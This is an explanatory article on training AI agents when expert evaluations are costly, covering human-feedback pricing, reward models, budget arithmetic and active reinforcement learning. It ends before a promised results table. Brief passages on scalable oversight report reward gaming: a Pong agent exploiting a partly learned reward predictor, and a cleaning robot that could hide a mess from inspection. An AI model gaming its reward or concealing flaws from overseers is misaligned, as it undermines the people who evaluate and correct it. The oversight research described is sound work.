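# Training AI agents when every evaluation is expensive: human feedback, physics simulation and laboratory experiments

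## What makes a score expensive in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour like its high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. Scoring a chess program takes almost no money, time or computation, since the rules determine who won. For many other tasks, a person has to read an essay, a physics solver has to simulate the airflow around a wing, or a laboratory has to make a molecule and test it. Training can require thousands of scores when the available money, time or computation is enough for far fewer, and this shortage affects both what developers can train and how they train it.

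### The training loop

Suppose a language model answers questions and a person grades each answer from 0 to 100. The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Here the state is a question x and the action is a whole answer y, so the policy is a distribution π(y | x). A rollout is one complete attempt, which may take hundreds of moves in a video game but here is one question with one answer. The reward r(x, y) is the number that the algorithm is designed to increase, here the grade. An expert score is a grade from the person or a result from an accurate simulator or an experiment. A proxy score is any number used in place of an expert score because it is easier to obtain. The evaluation budget is the number of expert scores that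 the developer can obtain.

Training goes round in a loop. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the person grades them. The algorithm compares each grade with the average for that question, then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The altered model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, the aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x),

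where θ stands for the model's parameters, and each update moves θ along an estimate of

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where b is the average grade for the question. The person's labour enters only through r. But the expectation runs over answers from π_θ, the policy as it stands at that moment, and so the grades have to be grades of on-policy answers, those that the current version of the model writes.

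Reinforcement learning requires a great many scores. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write 1,000-word short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. When the stronger model scored every training story, the average score rose by 39 points on a 100-point scale, over up to about 100,000 scored samples. Ye and Benton treat that result as an upper benchmark and do not consider such training practical.

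### Why old scores go stale

In image classification, a team can label a set of pictures once and train any number of models on it. Paul Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* explains why this does not work for a model that answers questions. A team could collect questions with human-written answers and train the model to imitate them, but then every answer unlike the human one counts as worthless, however good it is. The model never learns to outdo people on subjects that are easy for it, or to give a passable and openly incomplete answer when it cannot give a full one. Grading the model's own answers solves these problems, but the grades then apply to one model at one stage of its training. Once the model changes, it gives different answers, which nobody has graded. In a dialogue the questions change as well, because users react to the system's particular mistakes.

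A grade from an older policy can still count towards the average if we multiply it by π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x), which corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would give that answer. While the two policies are close, the ratio stays near 1 and the old grades remain useful. When the policies have moved apart, a few grades get very large weights and the estimate is mostly noise. Reweighting also cannot account for answers that the old policy would almost never have given, because there are no grades for them.

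Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran into the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. A judge compared two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and a separate network learned to predict reward from these comparisons. Agents did poorly when all the comparisons were gathered at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The predictor had learned only part of the reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. Careless human labelling cannot explain the failure, because the judge in these tests was a program that knew the true score.

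The rate of collecting fresh scores can vary during training. Christiano and colleagues asked for most of their comparisons early and let the rate fall in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so that the reward predictor had a decent start and could still stay accurate as the agent reached new situations. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the online approach to language models with an algorithm that updates both the reward predictor and the language model step by step as people's choices come in.

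### Cheap rollouts and costly outcomes

Collecting human feedback on a rollout usually costs much more than generating the rollout. Christiano and colleagues wrote that an agent's interactions with its environment are "often radically cheaper than human interaction", and their agents received human feedback on less than 1% of those interactions.

Generating an attempt can take longer than scoring it when a model reasons at length, because it may write many thousands of words before it answers. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which generating rollouts took from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 15 to 20 minutes as typical for one round of generation with a reasoning model of 32 billion parameters. Much of this training uses mathematics and coding problems,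 where a program can check the result, so generation accounts for most of the expense. Human grading raises the relative cost of scoring, but not always by much. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their computing already cost about as much as their non-expert labellers, so they had little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

When an agent is trained to design wings, the expensive step is instead producing the outcome to be scored. The policy proposes a shape in a moment, and reading the drag off a finished airflow calculation is easy, but computing the airflow around that shape takes hours. Laboratory work is similar. A model can suggest a molecule quickly and an instrument reports a number at the end, but somebody has to make the sample and wait for the test.

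A team with human graders can reduce the grading it needs by collecting finished answers, choosing the most useful ones to grade, and training a model to judge the rest. This works because the answers already exist. A team with a slow simulator has only proposals until it runs them, so any faster substitute has to predict their outcomes. That is a different task from judging finished work, and often a harder one.

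Teaching a robot by having people compare its attempts requires both human feedback and the attempts themselves. The attempts need either an accurate simulator or physical trials, which are expensive and may be unsafe. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) presents a method intended to avoid new attempts by drawing the comparisons from existing recordings of related tasks.

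### How the problem entered AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five research problems about accidents with machine learning. One of them, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by consulting a person, but evaluation takes too many resources to do often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few samples it gets. The paper separates this from cases in which the designer has written down the wrong objective. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on inspection after every training episode, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these do not perfectly track what the user cares about.

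They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for studying the problem. The agent plays N episodes and is judged on all of them, but it sees its reward on only a small fraction. Chance decides which rewards it sees in the random setting, while the agent requests them in the active setting, which they thought more interesting. The baseline is to discard the unscored episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which generally learns very slowly. The challenge is to use the unscored episodes to learn almost as fast as if the agent had seen every reward.

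Much of that work is finding proxies and learning when they work. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Amodei and colleagues saw a possible safety benefit in this. An agent that uses easily obtained signals to predict a rare, reliable evaluation has a reason to keep those signals accurate, because hiding a mess under the rug would make its predictions worse. The argument depends on the evaluation being reliable, because the agent gains by hiding the mess if the detailed inspection also misses it.

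As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple balancing task to see whether learning slows. Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, went much further the next year. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, though results on Atari games were more mixed. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* applied the framework to robots that keep learning after deployment, where the reward may depend on something as hard to measure as the user's emotional state.

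Later work formalized the problem of missing rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses "monitored" decision processes, in which a separate component, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees a reward it has earned. In one example, the agent can turn monitoring on with a button but receives a penalty while it is on. The best final policy goes straight to the goal without pressing the button, because the reward counts whether or not the agent observes it. The agent still has to press the button during training to find out where the goal is, so observing the reward is useful only for learning. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to rewards that the agent can never observe.

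Meanwhile, the meaning of "scalable oversight" shifted. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. This problem concerns the supervisors' competence and would remain even if evaluation were free. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties: the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour people have to evaluate.

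### The budget for a single action

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that cost should be central to scalable oversight. An AI system may take a very large number of actions, any one of which a person would eventually understand after enough investigation. If the developer has a total budget B of human labour and N actions to oversee, each action gets B/N on average. When an action takes more labour than its allowance to understand, the reviewer misses subtleties they would have caught with more time.

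In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI system is told to fix a bug, writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer must rate the work and determine whether it introduces a vulnerability, which requires understanding parts of the code base, the tests the system added and the purpose of the change. The reviewer needs to know how good this fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be. A day might be enough, but reviewers on a project with thousands of such changes may have only minutes for each.

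Shlegeris concedes that no budget would be enough to evaluate sufficiently subtle actions, and that for those "too expensive" and "impossible" amount to the same thing. He doubts that early transformative systems, which he expects to be not much smarter than people, would often act so subtly that spending a project's whole budget could not expose it. He offers no measurements for this judgement about future systems, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

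N is also a choice. If larger models learn more from each score, the best plan may be to collect far fewer scores and spend much more on each. Shlegeris described this possibility as neglected and asked for research on it. A reader replied with a paper that found larger reinforcement learning models more sample-efficient, but it studied a setting with several interacting agents, so it is weak evidence for a claim about language models.

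Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways that oversight of a given quality can fall short. Throughput, the number of scores a fixed budget yields, can be too low, and latency, the time each score takes to arrive, can be too high. If a laboratory test takes two weeks and 500 tests can run in parallel, the laboratory delivers 13,000 scores a year, but an algorithm that waits for each batch before updating the policy gets only 26 updates. A grader who needs one minute per answer delivers 480 scores in an eight-hour day, and the policy can change many times during that day. Hiring more graders or buying more equipment raises throughput but does not shorten individual tests. High latency harms online training because a late score describes a policy that has already changed. It also slows deployed agents that must wait for a reviewer's approval before they act.

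Ye and Benton designed their experiments for the situation Shlegeris describes, in which people could still judge models' outputs, but not as quickly or in as large a volume as models produce them.

### Choosing what to score

Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* lists three ways to make expensive feedback go further. A learned evaluator, now usually called a reward model, predicts the grades a person would give, and the policy trains on those predictions. With active learning, the person grades the cases that are likely to be most informative. Semi-supervised learning combines the few graded answers with a much larger amount of ungraded data. Active and semi-supervised learning were already standard research topics, but usually in settings where all labelled data is scarce. In the setting the essay describes, ordinary labelled data may be plentiful, and what is scarce is grades for the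 current policy's outputs.

Any plan that leaves some rollouts unscored needs an acquisition rule, which picks the rollouts or designs that an expert scores next. The simplest rule is to draw them at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained three reward predictors on different resamplings of the comparisons collected so far, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to use, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The reasoning is that a comparison adds little information if all three predictors already agree about it. In some tasks, however, this rule did worse than random choice. They called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank comparisons by the expected value of the information in the answer, which depends on how the answer would change what the agent does.

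## Working out what the evaluations cost and what the budget rules out

Before choosing which rollouts to score, a developer has to know how many scores the budget will buy. When people do the judging, one score costs roughly

c = k · w · t · (1 + m),

where w is the judge's hourly pay, t is the time in hours that one judgement takes, k is the number of people who judge each rollout, and m is the mark-up that recruiting platforms and quality checks add to the pay. A budget B then buys n = B / c scores. For a simulator, the price of computing hours replaces the wages, and for a laboratory test the price of the assay does.

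Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, including mark-up, and needs 30 minutes to judge one rollout. Each score then costs $50, so a budget of $50,000 buys 1,000 of them. At that rate, the 100,000 or so scores behind Ye and Benton's upper benchmark would cost $5 million and take 50,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 25 people.

A budget of 1,000 scores is too small for the plain training loop, which needs an expert score on every rollout. If the model writes eight answers to each question, the scores cover 125 questions, and at 25 questions per batch the policy gets only five updates. Christiano and colleagues, however, needed only 700 comparisons per task to train a reward predictor for their simulated robots. Judging short clips is much easier than half an hour of expert reading, but their work shows that a budget of this size can cover training a reward model and some checking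 of the result.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Most public evidence on pay comes from job advertisements. In October 2026 recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Surge AI, which sells training data, has offered management consultants and investment bankers $300 to $500 an hour and venture capital partners up to $1,000, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

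Typical pay is far lower. Mercor, a company that places experts with AI laboratories, reports average pay of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The same article reports that the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour and that simple tasks pay $12 to $25. A rate of $100 an hour is therefore ordinary for a specialist.

A single advertisement is a poor guide to the going rate, however. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily comparison of platforms, found in early December 2026 that the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while the worst-paying one offered $24. Workers may also earn less than advertised. Dagens PS, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that one firm offered data labellers €26 an hour or more, but workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

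The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor says it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures describe the same period, clients pay nearly $1.40 for each dollar of wages. At that markup, half an hour from an expert who earns $100 an hour would cost the developer nearly $70, of which the expert receives $50.

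Published figures for t, the time per judgement, are scarcer. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025), a paper on software engineering with very little labelled data, cites careful interviews in which experts took one to two hours to label ten examples, or 6 to 12 minutes each. It warns that labels get worse when experts have to rush through a large collection. Writing training material takes longer. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI systems to do their former jobs, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

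An AI judge costs almost nothing by comparison. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0011 per preference comparison when OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers to school mathematics problems in February 2025. They cite a price of $0.67 per human comparison from Google Cloud's annotation service, about 600 times as much. The AI price is probably out of date, and it applies to very short texts. At their quoted rate of $2.50 per million tokens, $0.0011 buys about 440 tokens, or a few hundred words. At the same rate, a judge that reads a 50,000-token record of an agent's work costs 12.5 cents, still far less than half an hour of an expert's time.

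The table applies these prices to the two quantities in the example. The minutes per judgement in the last three rows are assumptions.

| Kind of score | Price of one | $50,000 buys | 100,000 would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge comparing two short mathematics answers | $0.0011 | 45 million | $110 |
| Person comparing two answers, through an annotation service | $0.67 | 75,000 | $67,000 |
| Average AI trainer, $31 an hour, 10 minutes | $5.17 | 9,700 | $517,000 |
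| Expert, $100 an hour, 30 minutes | $50 | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Civil rights attorney, $400 an hour, 30 minutes | $200 | 250 | $20 million |

### What the laboratories spend

Nobody publishes good statistics on how much AI laboratories spend on human data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, collected rough estimates from investors and insiders that spending in 2025 was over $10 billion, with most of it coming from about five companies, which would be around $2 billion each.

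A crude check against company accounts suggests that the $10 billion estimate is possible but may well be high. Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The remaining $5.3 billion had to cover staff, sales and everything else as well as data, so $2 billion for data would have been a very large share. OpenAI had more room, since it spent roughly $19 billion on research and development that year, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion only in early 2026, so if the estimate is right, at least nine-tenths of the money went to other suppliers.

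EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, relaying Forbes, puts the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year. At $50 a score, that would buy ten million scores, but much of the money pays for writing questions and model answers, and some for building environments in which agents practise.

### Several judges or more rollouts

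A developer with money for 1,000 judgements can collect one on each of 1,000 rollouts or three on each of 333. Suppose each judge is right about which of two answers is better with probability p = 0.7, and the judges err independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Tripling the price thus raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Five judges reach 83.7%.

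For training, judging each rollout three times and taking the majority verdict is usually worse than judging more rollouts once each. A standard approximation in learning theory is that a label that is right with probability p, and wrong at random otherwise, carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as a perfect label. By that measure, 1,000 single judgements at 70% accuracy are equivalent to 160 perfect labels, and 333 majority verdicts to about 107. Asking a third judge only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time, gives equally accurate verdicts with an average of 2.42 judgements instead of 3. The budget then covers 413 rollouts, equivalent to about 133 perfect labels, which is still fewer than the 160 from single judgements.

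With these accuracies, however, paying three judges per rollout becomes the better use of the budget once a rollout costs about as much to produce as to judge. A team that pays for a physical robot trial and then asks one person to watch a short recording of it should ask two more people to watch it.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all three judges are persuaded by the same confident but wrong argument, the second and third judgements add nothing. Suppose the three always agree, rightly or wrongly, on half the rollouts and err independently on the other half. The majority is then right 74.2% of the time. An average of 70% can also include hard questions on which most judges are wrong. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right on such a question, a majority of three has only a 35.2% chance, so adding judges makes the label less accurate.

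*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) tested the choice on object detection, in which annotators draw boxes around things in images. It compared ways of splitting a fixed annotation budget between repeated and single labels, and found that a moderate share of repeats did no harm. On one of its datasets, performance had already levelled off, so giving up new images did little harm. Repeats were worth the money, though, only with learning methods that use the individual annotators' labels. Legal memos are very different from images, but the budget for them can also cover repeats when labelling more new items has stopped helping.

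A developer can also make scores cheaper by giving judges less time. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory, where the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Suppose that cutting the time per judgement from 30 minutes to 10 triples the number of judgements, and that judges given 30 minutes are right 80% of the time. The approximation above implies that the hurried judges must be right more than about 67% of the time, or the developer gets less information for the same money. If the hurried judges all err in the same direction, for example by favouring fluent answers, collecting more judgements will not help.

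Whether to buy weaker labels in bulk depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) set the price of a good label at $1 and of a weak one, produced by a small language model, at 10 cents, and trained a larger model first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the budget couldn't cover enough good ones to train on. Above $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels. In between, a mixture was best, because once extra weak labels barely improved the model, the rest of the money was better spent on good ones. The prices were arbitrary and the thresholds are specific to that experiment, but a budget for 1,000 expert scores is close to the upper threshold, where weak labels were barely worth buying.

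### Demonstrations or comparisons

The same expert can write a good answer for the model to imitate or judge which of two existing answers is better. Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to split a fixed budget between the two in over 1,000 training runs. They used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, and four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Each run began with a base model, one that has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant. It first imitated the demonstrations and then trained on the comparisons, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO minimises

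−E log σ( β [ log π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x) ] ),

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π₀ the model before this stage, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures had more comparisons than demonstrations, often three times as many. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

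Training without demonstrations failed, most clearly in mathematics. The base model often replied with only a word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step, and DPO penalized large departures from that behavior. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO taught the model the format and improved results on the mathematics test by 15 to 20%.

These results compare equal numbers of examples, which treats a demonstration and a comparison as costing the same. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. When they varied the cost ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, comparisons remained the better use of most of the money unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. Expert demonstrations may be toward the expensive end of that range. If a lawyer paid $100 an hour needs three hours to write a model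 memo and half an hour to compare two, $50,000 buys 167 demonstrations or 1,000 comparisons. A tenth of the budget buys only 16 demonstrations, far fewer than the hundreds used in the experiments. Such a team would do better to start from a model that has already been trained as a general assistant and can produce a memo in the right format. The experiments also used comparisons collected in advance, so they do not measure the benefit of judging new answers from the current policy.

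### How prices steer training

A program can test code or check a numerical answer for a tiny fraction of a cent, so a developer can afford hundreds of thousands of scores in mathematics and programming, compared with 1,000 for legal memos. Long tasks cost even more to score. If an expert needs a full day to assess a week-long project, each score costs $800 and the $50,000 buys 62. Even a developer who cares equally about all these skills will see more improvement per dollar in the ones that are cheap to check.

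ifeng gives this as the reason software engineering pulled ahead. Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but were often too unreliable to be useful, while in programming a model could try, run the code and try again. The account is plausible, but it is a journalist's summary rather than a controlled comparison, and programming also had plenty of training text and eager customers.

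Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* partly supports the idea that AI laboratories tend to train on work that is easy to check. It sorted the questions in 29 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, by occupation and counted an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks had five or more questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Ease of checking doesn't explain everything, though, because the benchmarks also covered 5 of 7 legal occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, where work is expensive to judge but lucrative to automate. Mercor sells expert data, so it benefits if people believe large gaps remain, and benchmarks are only an indirect sign of what laboratories train on.

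According to ifeng, laboratories have also paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what good work looks like in fields without an automatic test. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* found Mercor offering dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Once a laboratory has bought a written standard, a cheap judge can apply it to many answers. This turns a cost per score into a fixed cost, so laboratories can still train agents in fields that are expensive to judge. High prices delay and limit that training, and they favour the parts of a job that a checklist can capture.

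The pull would also weaken if larger models needed fewer scores, as Shlegeris suggested they might. If a model learns from 1,000 scores what an earlier one learned from 10,000, the developer can spend $50 on each score instead of $5, or use 30 minutes of the expert's time instead of 3. Evidence for this is thin. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, comparisons alone did little or nothing for the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions. That fits the idea, but all three models are small by current standards, and even the largest improved only modestly at mathematics.

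The data market has also shifted toward specialists. *Feeding the machine* attributes most of the recent improvements to techniques that use smaller datasets, which specialists make to order and AI laboratories buy at premium prices. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. According to Al Bayan, a speech and language consultant told reporters that a model learned so quickly from her corrections that it needed her less within weeks.

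Prices may also be higher because models no longer learn anything from easy questions. Mercor's experts have to write problems hard enough that the model fails before they correct its answer. Dagens PS reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who does similar work for Surge AI, described writing problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then getting the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. The hours spent on problems the model solves add to the cost of each one it fails, so a useful score can cost more even if the expert's hourly rate stays the same.

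## Deciding whether and where to pay for a score

A developer who can afford 1,000 expert scores still has to decide whether each one is worth its price. A score improves the agent only if it could change what the agent does. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, makes the decision whether to buy each score part of the learning problem. The agent earns reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a query cost c. It aims to maximise total reward, including reward it never sees, minus its total query costs.

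They assume that the score arrives immediately and that the agent can ask only about the step it has just taken. These assumptions are more realistic when a supervisor is watching a robot than when an expert grades finished memos a week later.

### When to stop paying

The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The agent has n rounds and chooses one of K machines in each. Machine i pays out at random with an average of μ_i, which the agent does not know. Krueger and colleagues measure performance by regret, the amount the agent loses by not playing the best machine for free from the start:

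Regret_n = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c Q_t) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n,

where μ* is the best machine's average, R_t is the payout in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see that payout and 0 if it does not. If the best machine averages 0.7 and the agent spends 100 rounds on one that averages 0.5, paying c = 2 to see every payout, its expected regret is 100 × (0.2 + 2) = 220. Nearly all of that is the cost of looking.

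Query costs also change how fast regret grows. If two machines' averages differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. In an ordinary bandit, each play of the worse machine loses Δ on average, so an agent loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ while learning which machine is better. An agent that never learns this loses up to Δn over n plays. Regret is largest when these two losses are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), and is then about n^(1/2).

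Suppose two machines differ in average reward by Δ, and each observation costs c, however small Δ is. Finding the better machine takes about 1/Δ² observations, so learning costs about c/Δ². Playing the worse machine for all n rounds loses Δn. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, which gives Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and regret of about c^(1/3) n^(2/3). With c = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the worst-case regret over a million rounds is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when observation is free.

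The best strategy is to pay for a score in every round up to some point and then stop for good. If a query is not worth its cost now, it will be worth even less in the next round, because the agent will have the same information and one round fewer to use what it learns. The cost, meanwhile, stays the same. This reasoning holds only if the machines do not change. The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on games and simulated robots kept reaching new situations, so the researchers kept collecting comparisons, though at a decreasing rate.

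It is difficult to work out when to stop paying to see rewards. For K machines that either pay out or don't, an exact calculation over n rounds has to consider on the order of n^(2K) possible states of knowledge, or 10¹² for two machines and 1,000 rounds. Many common exploration methods don't help, because they choose whichever action might turn out best. Paying c to see an action's reward is always worse by c than taking the same action without looking, so these methods never choose to look.

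An agent that compares the cost of one more query with the expected benefit of that query alone will usually stop querying too early. Suppose the agent knows that machine A pays out 60% of the time, and machine B has paid out in 4 of 8 observed plays. If the agent began with every payout rate equally likely, it now estimates B's rate at 5/10. One more payout would raise the estimate to only 6/11, or about 55%, and the agent would still prefer A, so the one-step value of the query is zero. But three payouts in a row, which the agent gives a 16% chance, would raise the estimate to 8/13, or 61.5%. With 10,000 rounds left, switching to B would then gain about 154. The three queries together are therefore worth about 24, and they cost little more than 6 at c = 2.

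Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic, which estimates how many queries it would take to change the agent's mind. Their estimate is

m = max{ 1, ⌈ 2 · minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1) Δᵢ)² ⌉ },

where Tᵢ is the number of observations of machine i, Δᵢ is how far its estimated average trails the leader's, and the brackets mean rounding up. The square is there because an estimate that moves up and down at random takes about d² steps to drift a distance d. The agent pays only if

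c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the leader now),

where α is a constant that the designer sets. Otherwise it plays the leader for all the remaining rounds without looking.

Suppose the runner-up has 19 observations and trails by 0.1. Then m = 2 × (20 × 0.1)² = 8, and at c = 2 changing the agent's choice would cost 16. If committing now has an expected regret of 0.025 per round over 2,000 remaining rounds, the total is 50, so with α = 1 the agent takes another observation. With 99 observations and the same gap, m is 200 and the cost is 400. The agent would stop even if the total expected regret were still 50, and by then it would be much lower.

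In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic did not quite beat the best alternative at either cost, but it was more robust across the two. Some alternatives ignored the query cost and sometimes performed poorly as a result. On a problem with six machines, the heuristic did slightly better than stopping at a time fixed in advance. Its results were also less sensitive to the choice of α than the other method's were to the choice of stopping time.

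### Which situations are worth scoring

In most reinforcement learning, actions also determine which situation, or state, the agent faces next. The agent can see where its actions lead without paying for a score, so it may be best to learn how the environment works first and buy scores afterwards. An optimal agent pays for a score when the expected value of the information exceeds the score's cost, c.

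Krueger and colleagues approximate that value by comparing two agents:

VOI = E[ V(π_inf) − V(π_ign) ].

The informed agent knows the reward for action a in state s and follows the policy π_inf, while the ignorant agent must guess it and follows π_ign. V is the total reward a policy earns in an episode, and the average is over all the environments the agent considers possible. Laboratory optimisation often uses a related quantity, expected improvement, which measures how much a test might improve on the best result so far.

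The number of times to query each state and action is then

N(s,a) = k · E · VOI / c,

where E is now the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query. Suppose 1,000 episodes remain, knowing a reward would improve each one by 0.02, a query costs 2, and k = 1. The information is worth 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 in total, so the agent queries 20 / 2 = 10 times.

This is generous. Ten queries cost as much as perfect knowledge of the reward would be worth, so by this estimate an agent with k = 1 would only break even, even if ten noisy observations were enough to learn the reward exactly. In the experiments the agent updated its estimates after every episode, which can end the querying sooner, but a smaller k would leave a safer margin.

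A developer with a fixed budget may not know c in units of reward, but can still use the rule to divide the budget by choosing c so that the total number of queries equals the number they can afford. Suppose 1,000 episodes remain and three situations have information values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. With k = 1, the rule gives 70/c queries in total. If the developer can afford 35, c must be 2, and the three situations get 20, 10 and 5 queries.

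Some states are never worth scoring. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the "long-Y", a corridor that forks at its far end. Every policy leads through the corridor, so a reward or penalty there changes every policy's total equally and doesn't affect which is best. Only the two states at the ends of the fork are worth querying. The starting position in chess is likewise not worth scoring, since every game passes through it. By the same reasoning, when an expert assesses an agent's work stage by stage, their time is better spent on the stages where the agent could have done something else.

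As expected, agents that estimated VOI separately for each state did better on the long-Y than agents that queried every state the same number of times. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, and on a small grid, simulating several values of N and using the most successful one in every state worked best. The VOI agents earned more reward on the chain but spent too much on queries, as one would expect from the arithmetic for k = 1. Never querying also did remarkably well on the chain when queries were expensive. Krueger and colleagues caution that these were not rigorous evaluations of the algorithms.

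### Choosing labels for recorded data

Their agent has to reach a state before it can request a score for it, whereas a developer with thousands of recorded rollouts can send any of them to an expert. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study this second case in *Which Rewards Matter?* They start with recordings that show each state, the action taken and the next state, but no rewards. They choose B states, where B is the budget, and get the reward for every recorded step from those states. The learner treats the missing rewards as zero and trains a policy with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The aim is to choose the states whose rewards lead to the best policy, whether or not those rewards are representative of the full set.

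Trying every possible set is hopeless beyond very small problems. With 50 states and a budget of 25, there are about 126 trillion sets, and testing 2,000 a minute would take roughly 120,000 years. Chaudhari and colleagues compared several simpler rules:

- Visitation sampling favours states that appear often in the recordings.
- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Guided sampling starts out like visitation sampling and gradually shifts towards states that lead to the one with the highest estimated value.

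They also tested on-policy versions of visitation and guided sampling, which count the states that the latest trained policy visits.

The table gives the average score on five small tasks when 30% of states had labels. Graph is a network of 16 nodes with a reward at every step. Tree is a branching path on which 15% of moves go the wrong way. CliffWalk has a large penalty for stepping off a cliff, FrozenLake is a slippery grid with holes, and TwoRooms has a narrow opening between the start and the goal. Higher scores are better, including on CliffWalk, where all scores are negative.

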